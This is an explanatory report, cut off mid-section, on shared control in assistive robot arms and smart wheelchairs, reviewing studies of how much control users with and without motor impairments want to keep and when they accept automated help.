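# Why users of assistive robots often want to keep control, and what makes them accept help

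## How do a person and a robot share control?

Assistive robots do physical work for people whose injury or illness limits their movement. They include robot arms that attach to a wheelchair or table, robots that bring food to the mouth, and powered wheelchairs that can partly steer themselves. The user may direct every movement, start the robot and let it finish the job, or share control with it. Engineers have put much work into shared control because directing every movement is slow and tiring, but some users still prefer to direct every movement themselves.

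### Six directions, two joystick axes

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked ten power wheelchair users, five of whom had a spinal cord injury, to make popcorn with a robot arm. The participants used a two-axis joystick to drive the arm, a Kinova Gen3 that stood on a table.

A robot's hand has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: it can travel in three directions (left and right, forward and back, up and down) and rotate around three axes. Opening and closing the gripper is a seventh movement. A two-axis joystick can control only two of these at a time, so the software divides them into groups, called control modes, and the user presses a button to switch modes. The popcorn study used four modes. One moved the hand across the table, one raised or lowered it and rolled the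 wrist, one tilted and turned the wrist, and one moved the fingers.

To put the lid on the popcorn jug, a participant with a spinal cord injury moves the robot's hand over the jug in one mode and lowers it in another. If the lid hangs crooked, she needs the wrist mode, and if the hand has meanwhile drifted off centre, she has to return to the first mode. This step took an average of 333 seconds and 46 mode switches, and only three of the ten participants managed it on the first try. The whole task took 940 seconds, nearly sixteen minutes, and 165 switches.

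People who cannot use a joystick have to switch between even more modes. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, tested a switch operated by sipping and puffing air, and another that responds to head movements. Each controls only one axis at a time, so the user needs six modes to move the robot's hand in all six ways.

Pressing the button accounts for only part of the delay. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa timed six able-bodied people who used a similar arm to dial a telephone number, pour water and unscrew a jar. Pauses around mode switches took up 17.4% of the time, so eliminating them entirely would save these users only about a sixth of their time. The pauses did not shorten noticeably over half an hour and more than 100 switches, so lack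 of practice does not obviously explain them, although half an hour is a short time to learn.

Much of the remaining difficulty comes from movements that require more than one mode. "Circular motion is hard," one of Herlant's participants said. To open a cabinet door, for example, the hand must move along an arc and turn as it goes. Twelve wheelchair users tried this with the joystick alone in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), and 39% of the attempts succeeded. Several participants avoided the wrist mode and pulled in straight lines, and the door often bounced back.

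Users also have to remember which mode the robot is in. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* describes mode errors, in which the user gives the correct command in the wrong mode and the robot does something else. Three people who used Kinova's JACO arm at home every day told Herlant and colleagues that keeping track of the mode took a lot of concentration. They often gave up on tasks such as eating and left them to their caregivers.

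### What the robot can take over

The smallest kind of help deals with the modes and leaves the steering to the user. *Point and Go* (2025) changes the directions in which the joystick moves the robot's hand. Its participants needed 76.8 seconds and 7.4 mode switches per trial with the new arrangement, compared with 111.9 seconds and 11.1 switches with ordinary modes. *LAMS* (2025) uses a large language model to select the mode during the task, and its participants switched modes by hand less often than with the alternatives.

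A robot can also take over the difficult movements. In the 2024 popcorn study, Styler and colleagues had each participant perform the task a second way. The participant steered the arm roughly into place until the camera on its wrist recognised a printed tag on the dispenser or the lid. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and tapping it started an automatic action such as grasping the cup and pouring the kernels. The average time fell to 328 seconds and the number of switches to 17. Everyone did this version first, so practice should have favoured the joystick, which makes the gap more convincing. However, the participants had better use of their arms than most people who own such a robot, so the gap may differ for owners.

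In direct teleoperation, the user commands every movement of the robot and receives no automatic help. In full autonomy, the robot carries out the task by itself once someone has started it. In shared autonomy, the robot's movement depends on both the user's input and the robot's own plan. Blending, the most common form of shared autonomy, averages the user's command with the robot's. Many blending systems give no help until one goal looks clearly more likely than the others.

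The robot can also start helping before the user's goal is certain. If two cups stand side by side at the far end of the table, the hand has to move forward whichever one the user wants. The robot can speed up this forward movement and leave the choice between the cups until the paths separate.

Papers define "shared control" and "shared autonomy" differently. In the two popcorn studies, "shared control" means automatic actions that the user starts, and "shared autonomy" means those that the system starts. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) uses "shared autonomy" for any combination of the user's signal with the robot's, as this report does.

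### Blending as a weighted average

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many older kinds of help, such as software that steers a hand around obstacles or guides it along a fixed path, fit one formula:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The weight α, called the assistance level, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the arm executes only the user's command, which is direct teleoperation, and at 1 it executes only the robot's.

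Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right. We can write this command as (1, 0), where the first number is movement to the right and the second is movement forward. The robot's plan is to go forward, which is (0, 1).

With α = 0.25, the output is 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.75 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 0.25). The hand still moves mostly to the right, but about 18 degrees away from the direction the user pushed. With α = 0.5, the output is (0.5, 0.5), and the hand moves 45 degrees away from the user's direction.

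The average is also shorter than either command, so the hand would slow down whenever the two point in different directions. Collier and colleagues avoided this in their system by blending only the direction and taking the speed from the joystick, except very close to the target.

If the user pushes right and the robot's plan is to go left at the same speed, weighting the two commands equally (α = 0.5) cancels them and the hand stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always free it with some other input, unless the software counters every input the user could give. Their proof guarantees that the hand can move, but not that it will go where the user wants.

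### How the robot estimates the goal

The robot needs a goal before it can plan a movement. In most blending systems the user never states one, so the software estimates it from the user's joystick inputs. It starts with a list of possible goals, such as the cups on a table, and gives each a probability. Inputs that make progress towards a cup raise its probability, and inputs that lead away from it lower it.

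The simplest rule picks whichever cup is nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out that this rule ignores useful information about where the hand came from. Suppose the hand has moved 30 cm to the right from its starting point. A red cup now stands 20 cm straight ahead of it, and a blue cup stands 30 cm further to the right. The nearest-cup rule picks the red one. But a user who wanted the red cup from the start could have moved 36 cm diagonally to reach it. Going through the hand's present position takes 50 cm, a detour of 14 cm, while the path to the blue cup involves no detour. A rule that compares these paths with the shortest possible ones therefore favours the blue cup, on the assumption that people steer fairly directly towards what they want. That assumption is not always safe with a joystick that moves the hand in only two directions at a time.

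The estimate then affects the movement in two ways, because it determines the robot's command and often the weight of that command as well. Many systems raise α as their confidence in the inferred goal rises. One measure of confidence that Dragan and Srinivasa propose depends on distance:

confidence = 1 − (distance to the inferred goal ÷ D), and never less than 0

Suppose D, the distance beyond which the robot gives no help, is 40 cm and α equals the confidence. If the software picks the red cup, 20 cm away, α is 0.5. A user who is pushing right towards the blue cup then gets the diagonal movement of the worked example and has to work against the robot. If the software picks the blue cup, 30 cm away, α is only 0.25, but its value hardly matters because both commands point right, and so does any average of them. Users therefore notice a high assistance level mainly when the robot's plan differs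 from their own.

Designers can choose how α depends on the robot's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if α stays small even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if α is large even when it is unsure. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded from a user study that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. Users can also adjust the function themselves, as people with and without spinal cord injuries did in the project behind Northwestern University's *Shared Control*.

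### Control over the goal and control over the motion

It is more useful to distinguish control over the goal from control over the motion than to describe control as one quantity divided between the user and the robot, using a single number such as α. Control over the goal is the power to decide what is done, when, and whether it is done at all. Control over the motion is the power to decide how the robot moves while doing it.

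Herlant and colleagues sorted control systems in a similar way. In some, the user is an "indicator of goals" who selects from a list, and in others, a "provider of motion" who steers. In the popcorn study, participants using only the joystick had both kinds of control. When they used the touchscreen, they gave up control of the motion during each automatic action, but they still decided which action to start and when.

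| Arrangement | Control over the goal | Control over the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | User | User |
| Automatic mode switching | User | User, though the software selects which directions the joystick drives |
| Automatic actions that the user starts | User | Robot, until the action ends |
| Blending with an inferred goal | User in principle, but the robot pulls towards its own estimate | Both, in proportion to α |
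| Full autonomy, user selects the goal | User | Robot |
| Full autonomy, robot selects the goal | Robot | Robot |

Blending can interfere with the user's goal as well as with the motion, although it can seem like the gentler form of help because the user keeps some control over the motion at every moment. The robot acts on an estimate of the goal, which may be wrong, and it may then pull strongly towards the wrong cup. If the user taps the right cup on a touchscreen instead, the robot doesn't have to estimate the goal.

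Participants in two studies of "full autonomy" may have given up quite different kinds of control, depending on the details of each design. In the system that Collier and colleagues built, the arm moves only while the user is pushing the joystick, even at α = 1. At that setting, the robot determines the direction entirely, but the user sets the speed and can stop the arm by letting go.

### What studies measure

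Studies of assistive robots measure performance by whether the task succeeded, how long it took, and how often the user switched modes and how much joystick input they gave. Some also measure the length of the hand's path. Success has no standard definition. In their 2025 study, Styler and colleagues allowed five minutes for each step and any number of attempts, while Collier and colleagues required the object to be inside the gripper the first time it closed.

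Researchers also ask participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Participants may also say how much they liked each arrangement, rank the arrangements, or choose one to use. Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The System Usability Scale measures ease of use with ten statements that yield a score from 0 to 100. A rating can't replace a ranking or a choice, because someone can rate two arrangements equally highly and still strongly prefer one.

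Users' opinions of a robot's help can differ from their measured performance because users know how much of the work the robot did, and completion time doesn't show this. Speed may also matter less to the user than to the researcher, particularly if the user wants to learn how to work the arm.

Recorded measures such as completion time and the number of mode switches don't capture very well how hard a task feels. Nejati Javaremi and Argall compared these measures with the difficulty reported by 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people. Among the uninjured people, the correlation between completion time and reported difficulty was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among those with spinal cord injuries it was 0.29, so time accounted for only about 8% of the variation in difficulty. For mode switches, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.26. The groups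 were small and differed in age, but the result is a reason not to judge help for disabled users by completion time alone, or by tests on students.

Even questionnaire results from the same study can conflict. In the 2024 popcorn study, the automatic actions significantly reduced mental demand, but usability scores did not differ significantly, and seven of the ten participants preferred the joystick. With so few participants, only a large difference in usability would have been statistically significant. They had also never used a robot arm before and spent at most two hours with this one, so their answers are first impressions and don't establish whether they would keep using either arrangement at home.

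## Do people prefer to keep control when help improves the result?

In the popcorn study, seven of ten participants preferred the joystick, although the automatic actions cut the task time to about a third. Ten people are too few to show that most users would prefer the joystick. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. In larger comparisons, people usually feel less in control when a robot does more of the work, but many choose its help anyway, especially when the task is hard.

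*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (preprint 2017, journal version 2018), reports two experiments that show both tendencies. Each compares blending with a kind of help that starts earlier and does more.

### Help before the goal is clear

A blending system that waits for one goal to stand out may have to wait until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani and colleagues' robot helps from the first movement. For every movement it could make, it estimates the cost of then going on to each possible goal, and it chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

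expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after the movement)

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot moves in the direction that most reduces the expected distance left to travel. If both cups are equally likely to be the target, moving a centimetre forward shortens the path to each by about 0.97 cm. Moving a centimetre to the right shortens one path by about a quarter of a centimetre and lengthens the other by about as much, so on average it gains nothing. The robot therefore moves straight ahead. If the probability of the right-hand cup rises to 80%, the best direction is about 9 degrees to the right, compared with 14 degrees for heading straight to that cup.

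The robot plans as if it will learn the user's goal immediately after the next movement. This simplification, the "hindsight optimization" of the title, makes the calculation fast enough to run while the user steers, but it also means that the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

This continuous help should save time, but it also takes away some control over the motion before the user has shown a clear goal.

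### Faster grasping, less control

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They moved the hand in all three directions with two small joysticks, so they never had to switch modes, and closed the fingers with a button. Before each trial, the experimenter told them which object to grasp, but did not explain how the two methods differed. Half started with blending and half with continuous help.

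Participants were faster and used the joystick less with continuous help, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. If the two methods really felt the same, a difference in feeling at least this large would appear by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments (p = 0.007).

The participants also rated which method they preferred, from 1 (blending) to 7 (continuous help). Their average answer was 2.90, which is closer to blending but not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. With ten people, the difference would be significant in a standard t-test if the answers had a standard deviation below about 1.5 points. This suggests that the participants disagreed quite a lot, and that some preferred the faster method.

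Javdani and colleagues' joystick recordings illustrate this disagreement. One participant, who preferred continuous help, let the robot do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. This person never pushed in one direction, because the robot already moved that way on its own whichever object it had to reach.

Another participant preferred blending, despite finishing faster with continuous help, and sometimes gave inputs that opposed the robot's movement. Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known which object the participant wanted, and the inputs opposed that movement too. So the participant objected to how the robot approached the object, not only to which object it approached. Two people's recordings can't establish how common either pattern is, but they show that a user may still want to control the robot's motion when it has guessed the goal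 correctly.

The grasping result also counts against the common assumption in the field that people like a robot more the faster it gets the task done. Bowman, Zhang and Zhang write in *An Intent-based Task-aware Shared Control Framework for Intuitive Hands Free Telemanipulation* (2020) that studies have repeatedly challenged this link, citing Javdani and colleagues among others.

### Four ways to get a bite of food

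For the second experiment, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to pick up bites of food with a small Kinova arm. This time the participants used a two-axis joystick and had to switch modes. They tried direct teleoperation, blending, continuous help and full autonomy. Under full autonomy, the robot also chose which bite to take.

The participants felt less in control at each step from direct teleoperation to full autonomy, but their preferences did not follow the same order. They ranked continuous help above blending (p = 0.006), although they felt less in control with it. On average, they ranked direct teleoperation above full autonomy, but this difference was not significant.

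Comparing every pair of the four methods takes six tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. The preference for continuous help over blending would still be significant at that threshold. The clearest preference in the experiment is therefore for more help, and the preference for direct teleoperation over full autonomy is only a trend.

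Even if that trend is real, it is hard to interpret, because full autonomy took away control over both the motion and the goal. A participant who disliked it may have minded that the robot moved by itself, or may have wanted a different bite. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed another condition in which the participant points to a bite and the robot fetches it without further input. If people liked that condition as much as continuous help, losing the choice of bite would be the more likely reason that full autonomy ranked low.

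Participants felt more in control when the robot helped less, and the difference was significant in the grasping experiment. But neither experiment found a significant preference for the method with less help, so they give only weak evidence that users prefer to keep control.

### What a harder task changes

Preferences between blending and continuous help went in opposite directions in the grasping and feeding experiments. A plausible reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. Grasping was easy because participants could move the hand in any direction without switching modes, so continuous help could improve little. With a two-axis joystick, the same amount of help saves the user more trouble.

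Older evidence supports this explanation. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011), 22 novices steered a simulated arm with six joints through cluttered spaces by clicking and dragging with a mouse. Two of the five control methods only turned the mouse input into movement. The other three also avoided obstacles, and participants felt noticeably less in control with these. One of the three, a motion planner that worked out a path around the obstacles in real time, completed the tasks twice as fast as any other method and received high ratings for safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction.

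Each participant in that study used only one method, so none could compare methods. The 22 participants were split into five groups, so only four or five people used each method. The ratings show that people can be very satisfied with a robot that does a lot for them, but not that they would have picked it over manual control.

Other studies seemed to contradict these results. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy. Collier and colleagues mention a feeding study whose participants tended to prefer methods that gave them more control but took more effort. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that You and Hauser's tasks were harder than Kim and colleagues', judging difficulty by how much time the stronger help saved.

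If a task counts as hard when help saves a lot of time on it, then saying that people want more help on hard tasks is close to saying that they want help when it makes a big difference. In *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023) also interpret You and Hauser's results to mean that users tolerate a loss of control and less predictable movement only in return for a large gain in performance.

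These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the studies differed in other ways. Javdani and colleagues' two experiments used different robots and joysticks, and the participants in the grasping experiment knew about robotics. You and Hauser tested novices in simulation, while Kim and colleagues worked with disabled people over three weeks. A better test would give the same people an easy and a hard version of one task, with the same robot and the same choice of help. If difficulty matters, people should choose more help on the hard version. That outcome is likely given the studies above, but it isn't clear from them how much help must improve the result before a particular person gives up control.

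### Control that users don't miss

Some help seems to need no such compensation. Wang and colleagues used a robot arm that copies the user's hand movements. The ordinary version copies every movement and rotation as exactly as it can, while the other version may deviate where the task allows. When the user writes with a pen, for example, the tip must be in the right place, but the robot may tilt the pen by up to 30 degrees or spin it around its axis. When the user drops an envelope into a mailbox, the robot may shift the envelope sideways by up to 5 cm, because the slot is wide enough.

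Twenty people tried both versions on five tasks, including erasing lines, carrying a full cup and pouring binder clips from one cup to another. They performed equally well or better with the flexible version. They also felt more in control of it and found it more predictable and trustworthy, although the robot followed their hands less exactly.

A likely reason is that the robot could never fully copy the user's hand movements. A robot arm has different joints and limits from a human arm, and when it tries to follow a hand exactly, it can jerk or get into positions from which it moves badly. The flexible version gives up accuracy the task doesn't need so that it can follow the user better where accuracy matters.

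This help differs from the kind that Javdani and colleagues tested because the robot doesn't estimate a goal or pull towards it, so it has little occasion to oppose the user. Still, the result shows that the feeling of control doesn't always fall as the robot decides more. Users may hardly notice losing control of a pen's angle, but they notice at once if the robot moves the tip.

### Sharing the steering or taking turns

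A user can also keep control by taking it back when needed. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with shared control on a telepresence robot, a mobile robot that sends live video to a distant user. Participants viewed a simulation through a virtual-reality headset. The robot drove along a forest path to a fixed destination, but it couldn't detect the pools of toxic waste or the people on the way, so participants had to steer it around them. A one-second delay between command and movement imitated a slow connection.

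With switching control, the robot drove by itself until the participant pressed a button and steered it directly. With shared control, the robot kept driving, and the participant could ask it to shift its path by up to 5 metres to the left or right. The robot then planned a new route through that area if obstacles allowed.

The team had designed this version of shared control to fix a complaint about their earlier system. In that system, the robot went back to its own plan as soon as the user stopped steering, and participants felt they were "fighting against the robot." In the new system, the user's changes to the path last longer.

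In the first experiment, 11 of 20 participants preferred switching and nine preferred sharing. In the second, 20 other people also had to spot animals in the forest while driving, which took up their attention. Shared control should have had an advantage here, but participants split ten to ten. Across both experiments, 21 of 40 people chose switching. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just over a third to about two thirds, so the near-even split doesn't prove that users in general have no preference.

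The ratings for feeling in control were just as close. They averaged 5.3 with sharing and 5.1 with switching in the first experiment, and 5.45 and 5.65 in the second. None of the differences in feeling of control, workload or completion time were significant. Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a difference and if there is none. For the feeling of control, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference.

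Participants who preferred switching often said it gave them more control. Those who preferred sharing said it took less effort, and some found it easier to shift the path than to steer with a delay. The team suspected that personality might explain this split, so in the second experiment they measured locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. The two groups' scores were nearly the same (29.4 and 30.8).

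In both arrangements, the robot drove itself most of the time and headed for the same destination, so the study doesn't show whether people would give up direct teleoperation. Its results suggest that when a robot drives by default, a button that gives the user full control isn't clearly better or worse than a way to adjust the robot's plan.

### Comparisons from the past year or so

In most newer studies, people want some help. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants drove a robot with direct control and with two kinds of shared control, one of them new. Most preferred the new kind and rated it significantly quicker and more useful than direct control, but they rated the two similarly for ease and for how much they wanted them. Some experts who could already drive smoothly noticed few differences. Others complained that the robot sometimes overrode their commands. With the new kind,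 2.7% of runs ended without reaching the goal.

Only one participant preferred the other kind of shared control. It led to about as many collisions as direct control, but participants rated it much less safe. So people may not like added help even when it does no measurable harm.

Twelve people made a similar choice in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026). Ten preferred shared autonomy with cues about what the robot intended to do, one preferred it without the cues, and one preferred no help. In both studies, the favourite was the method the researchers had developed, and participants may notice which one that is, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the majority.

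The type of help and the user's skill can also matter more than the amount of help. *AssistDLO* (2026) tested help with handling cables, ropes and similar objects that bend as a robot moves them. In their ratings, users overall wanted the assisted versions significantly more than unassisted teleoperation (p < 0.001). Novices preferred help that changed the robot's movement, but experts found this kind harder to anticipate and preferred visual help, which made the scene easier to understand and left all the steering to them. A skilled user can therefore want help and still want to control the motion.

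This fits the difficulty explanation, since a task that is hard for a novice may be easy for an expert. It may also help explain why the participants in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, who all had experience in robotics, tended to prefer blending.

People may also need time to get used to help. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested operators who controlled two robot arms at once. At first, those without help reported less mental and physical workload than those with help. On the first task, they also reported the fewest negative feelings, while those with a fixed form of help reported the most. A third version, which adjusted the help to the operator's state, gave operators a greater sense of control than the fixed help did, but their overall satisfaction was slightly lower. The paper attributes the lower satisfaction to changes in the help that made it somewhat unpredictable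 early on. Preferences that people report in the first few minutes may partly reflect the effort of learning what the robot will do.

*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), a study of a prosthetic hand, provides the strongest counterexample to a general preference for control. The manual mode was the most accurate and scored highly for control and reliability, but users liked it least because it demanded constant effort. They liked the autonomous mode fairly well, accepting lower accuracy in return for less work. In informal timing, grasping and releasing an object took 2 to 3 seconds in autonomous mode and 5 to 6 seconds in manual mode.

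In a hybrid mode, users did not have to direct the whole movement, but they still decided when the hand let go of an object by making a gesture. Waiting for the gesture added a second or two to each cycle. The hybrid mode was about as accurate as the manual mode and about as popular as the autonomous one.

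## What do people with motor impairments prefer?

The 23 people who tried Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot could all feed themselves with a fork. Someone who can't lift a fork has more to gain from the robot and may find it more tiring to steer, so she may be more willing than those volunteers to accept help. But someone who relies on other people for most daily tasks may also want to keep control of the few she can direct herself. Studies with disabled participants are small, and the one researchers often cite as evidence that people prefer manual control supports that claim only weakly.

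### Three weeks with a robot arm

That study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), included ten people with spinal cord injuries from support groups in Florida. They had lived with their injuries for nearly 17 years on average, and most couldn't pick up any of the six test objects without help from a robot or another person.

The team randomly divided them into two groups. The manual group moved and turned the robot's gripper with 18 buttons. The automatic group clicked on an object in the picture from a camera on the gripper, and the robot then reached for it and grasped it. People in this group still chose what the robot picked up, but its motion was fully autonomous.

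Each participant practised once a week for three weeks, for one to two hours at a time, under an occupational therapist's supervision. They fetched things such as a juice bottle and a remote control from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Afterwards they filled in a version of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale, which measures how a device affects a person's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, from −3 (most negative) to +3 (most positive).

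Kim and colleagues expected the automatic group to be more satisfied because it worked faster and with far fewer clicks, but its average satisfaction score was slightly lower. The table shows the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Automatic control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
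| Mean | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

### How much the satisfaction scores can show

Both groups rated the arm highly, and the manual group rated it 0.19 points higher on a scale with a six-point range. Kim and colleagues don't report the group sizes or a significance test for this difference. If each group had five people, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.57, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 points in favour of automatic control to 1 point in favour of manual control.

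Almost the whole gap comes from the adaptability scores. The manual group scored 0.21 points higher on competence but 0.20 points lower on self-esteem, so these two differences nearly cancel out. If people liked manual control because they were proud of doing the task themselves, we would expect the manual group to have higher self-esteem scores. The self-esteem difference doesn't support that explanation, but it is too small to count against it.

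The scale also doesn't measure which kind of control people would prefer. The team's laboratory, the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, published its interview questions in *Clinical Activities*, and one is whether the participant had a chance to use both modes. Some people may have tried both, but the satisfaction scores still come from two separate groups. The interviews are better evidence of a wish for control. Participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but they also liked being in charge when they controlled the arm manually.

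Kim and colleagues also compared satisfaction with performance. People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and the correlation was strong in the automatic group (−0.9) but weak in the manual group (−0.3). They concluded that users tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's. That may be true, but with five people in each group, the two correlations could easily differ this much by chance.

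In *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, a set of slides about the same study, Kim (2009) suggested the simpler explanation that automatic control was slower and less convenient than its users had expected. When it worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. A better robot might therefore have closed the gap in satisfaction without giving its users more control.

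### Why accounts of the speed differ

Later papers describe the completion times differently, partly because the manual group improved. Over the full three weeks, the automatic group was faster, with a clear advantage on the low shelf. There, the gripper often blocked the manual users' view, and they struggled to find a good angle for objects lying on their sides. On the counter-height shelf, the two groups took about the same time, although the automatic group needed fewer clicks.

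Automatic control was faster on average over the study, but the manual group got faster with practice, while the automatic group's times hardly changed. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that both groups had similar completion times by the end, though automatic control still took significantly less effort.

To compare separate groups, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements, such as the same person's times with two methods. The result for the number of clicks (Z = −7.96) is also far too extreme for a test on ten people, which suggests that the analysis counted each person's repeated trials as independent. Automatic control very probably reduced the number of clicks, since one click replaced a whole series of commands, but the evidence on speed is less certain than the p-values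 suggest.

The journal article's abstract claims only that automatic control did not raise satisfaction in line with the improvement in performance. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) cites the article for "significantly higher satisfaction" in the manual group, a stronger claim that the scores from 2010 don't support.

### Being fed by a robot

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues let people compare different amounts of help directly. Ten people with impaired mobility ate pieces of apple, strawberry and melon from a fork held by a robot arm. Six had greater limitations than the other four, mostly from injuries at the very top of the spinal cord.

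In the "low autonomy" mode, the participant chose a piece of fruit and then made three more decisions: whether the fork should go in vertically or at an angle, when the robot should bring the food, and at which of two angles it should enter the mouth. The robot carried out all the movements, so even in this mode the participant could control the motion only by choosing between ready-made movements. The robot did far more for the user than an arm with a joystick does. In each of three "partial autonomy" modes, the robot made one of those three decisions itself.

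After each trial, participants rated their control over the meal, the effort compared with full autonomy, and their willingness to use the robot every day. The ratings did not differ significantly between the modes. Participants found low autonomy more effortful than the fully autonomous mode they had tried earlier, but handing over a single decision didn't noticeably reduce the effort. They still had to answer the robot's other questions.

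Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy is not always better. But they found no clear preference either way among their ten participants, and with so few people, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The study design also put the automated modes at a disadvantage. The team staged errors in some partial-autonomy trials but made sure that any skewering method a user chose would work, although they acknowledge that real users can also choose badly.

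Another eight people with impaired mobility watched videos in which an actor used the robot. They tended to rate low autonomy above partial autonomy with errors, though the difference was again not significant. They all saw the videos in the same order, and they could only imagine the effort of answering the robot's questions before each bite.

The participants who ate with the robot were fairly tolerant of mistakes. On average, they would accept errors in about 30% of pick-ups and 25% of transfers to the mouth. However, the robot in the experiment always recovered after one try, so people may have been judging mistakes that caused them little trouble. Nobody noticed the third kind of staged error, in which the robot waited five seconds after the person opened their mouth.

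None of the ten participants used direct teleoperation in the study, but one had access to a similar arm without automatic functions. He estimated that picking up one piece of fruit with that arm and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes, while the study's trials averaged a minute and a half. Directing every movement was hardly a practical way for him to eat.

People who can't realistically steer the robot may still want to decide some things. One study participant with an injury at the top vertebra of the neck wanted to give a single command and let the robot "decide everything else", but also wanted to control its speed. Other participants used the robot's faster setting and still found parts of the process slow.

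### Driving and being driven

Control is a different question for users of powered wheelchairs, because the robot moves their whole body. Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite an earlier study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries wanted to keep as much control as possible. A study of older people with both mobility and cognitive impairments provides detailed evidence.

For *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (2016), Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues worked with ten residents, aged 62 to 98, from three care homes in British Columbia. Five had previously been unable to get permission to use a powered wheelchair. A researcher nearby used a second joystick to make the wheelchair appear to avoid obstacles automatically. This Wizard-of-Oz method let the residents try functions that the team hadn't yet built.

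The residents tried three modes:

- In the basic safety mode, the wheelchair slowed down within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm, and the resident had to find a way around.
- In the steering correction mode, the resident drove, but the wheelchair turned away from nearby obstacles without stopping.
- In the automatic mode, the wheelchair drove to the destination by itself, and the resident could only stop it.

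Each resident used every mode in five situations, such as entering a lift or parking under a table, and then ranked the modes, giving 50 rankings in total. Residents preferred steering correction to basic safety in 28 rankings and basic safety in nine. They also preferred steering correction to the automatic mode, by 26 rankings to 17. They preferred the automatic mode to basic safety by 26 to 18, but this difference was not significant. In each comparison, the remaining rankings showed no clear preference.

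The residents' favourite mode therefore gave some help but left the driving to them. The 50 rankings are weaker evidence than rankings from 50 people would be, because each resident gave five. No comparison was significant in any single situation. The team also left out unaided driving for safety reasons, so the study can't show whether residents would have preferred a wheelchair with no help.

The basic safety mode gave residents the most responsibility for steering but did worst. When the wheelchair stopped, it overrode the resident's command without helping with the next movement. One man complained that it left him to find free space by trial and error. Steering correction changed his direction but let him keep moving. Both modes limited residents' control, but residents seem to have minded losing speed more than having their course corrected.

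All ten participants said at some point that they would rather drive than be driven. Some also wanted control over the goal. One woman wanted the wheelchair to go where she wanted, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. A man objected when spoken directions took him on a different route from the one he had in mind.

The automatic mode was more popular in the hallway task, where five residents preferred it to steering correction and two preferred steering correction. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that this is because hallways are repetitive, tiring and often crowded at mealtimes. The numbers are too small to confirm this, but residents did say they would like the wheelchair to take over in some situations, including crowds, tight spaces and unfamiliar routes.

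### Halfway between manual and automatic

At a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf, Goldau and colleagues asked 24 wheelchair users how much automation they wanted. The participants were 19 to 68 years old and had conditions including muscular dystrophy, multiple sclerosis and stroke. Nearly all had limited use of their arms and hands, and three could not use them at all.

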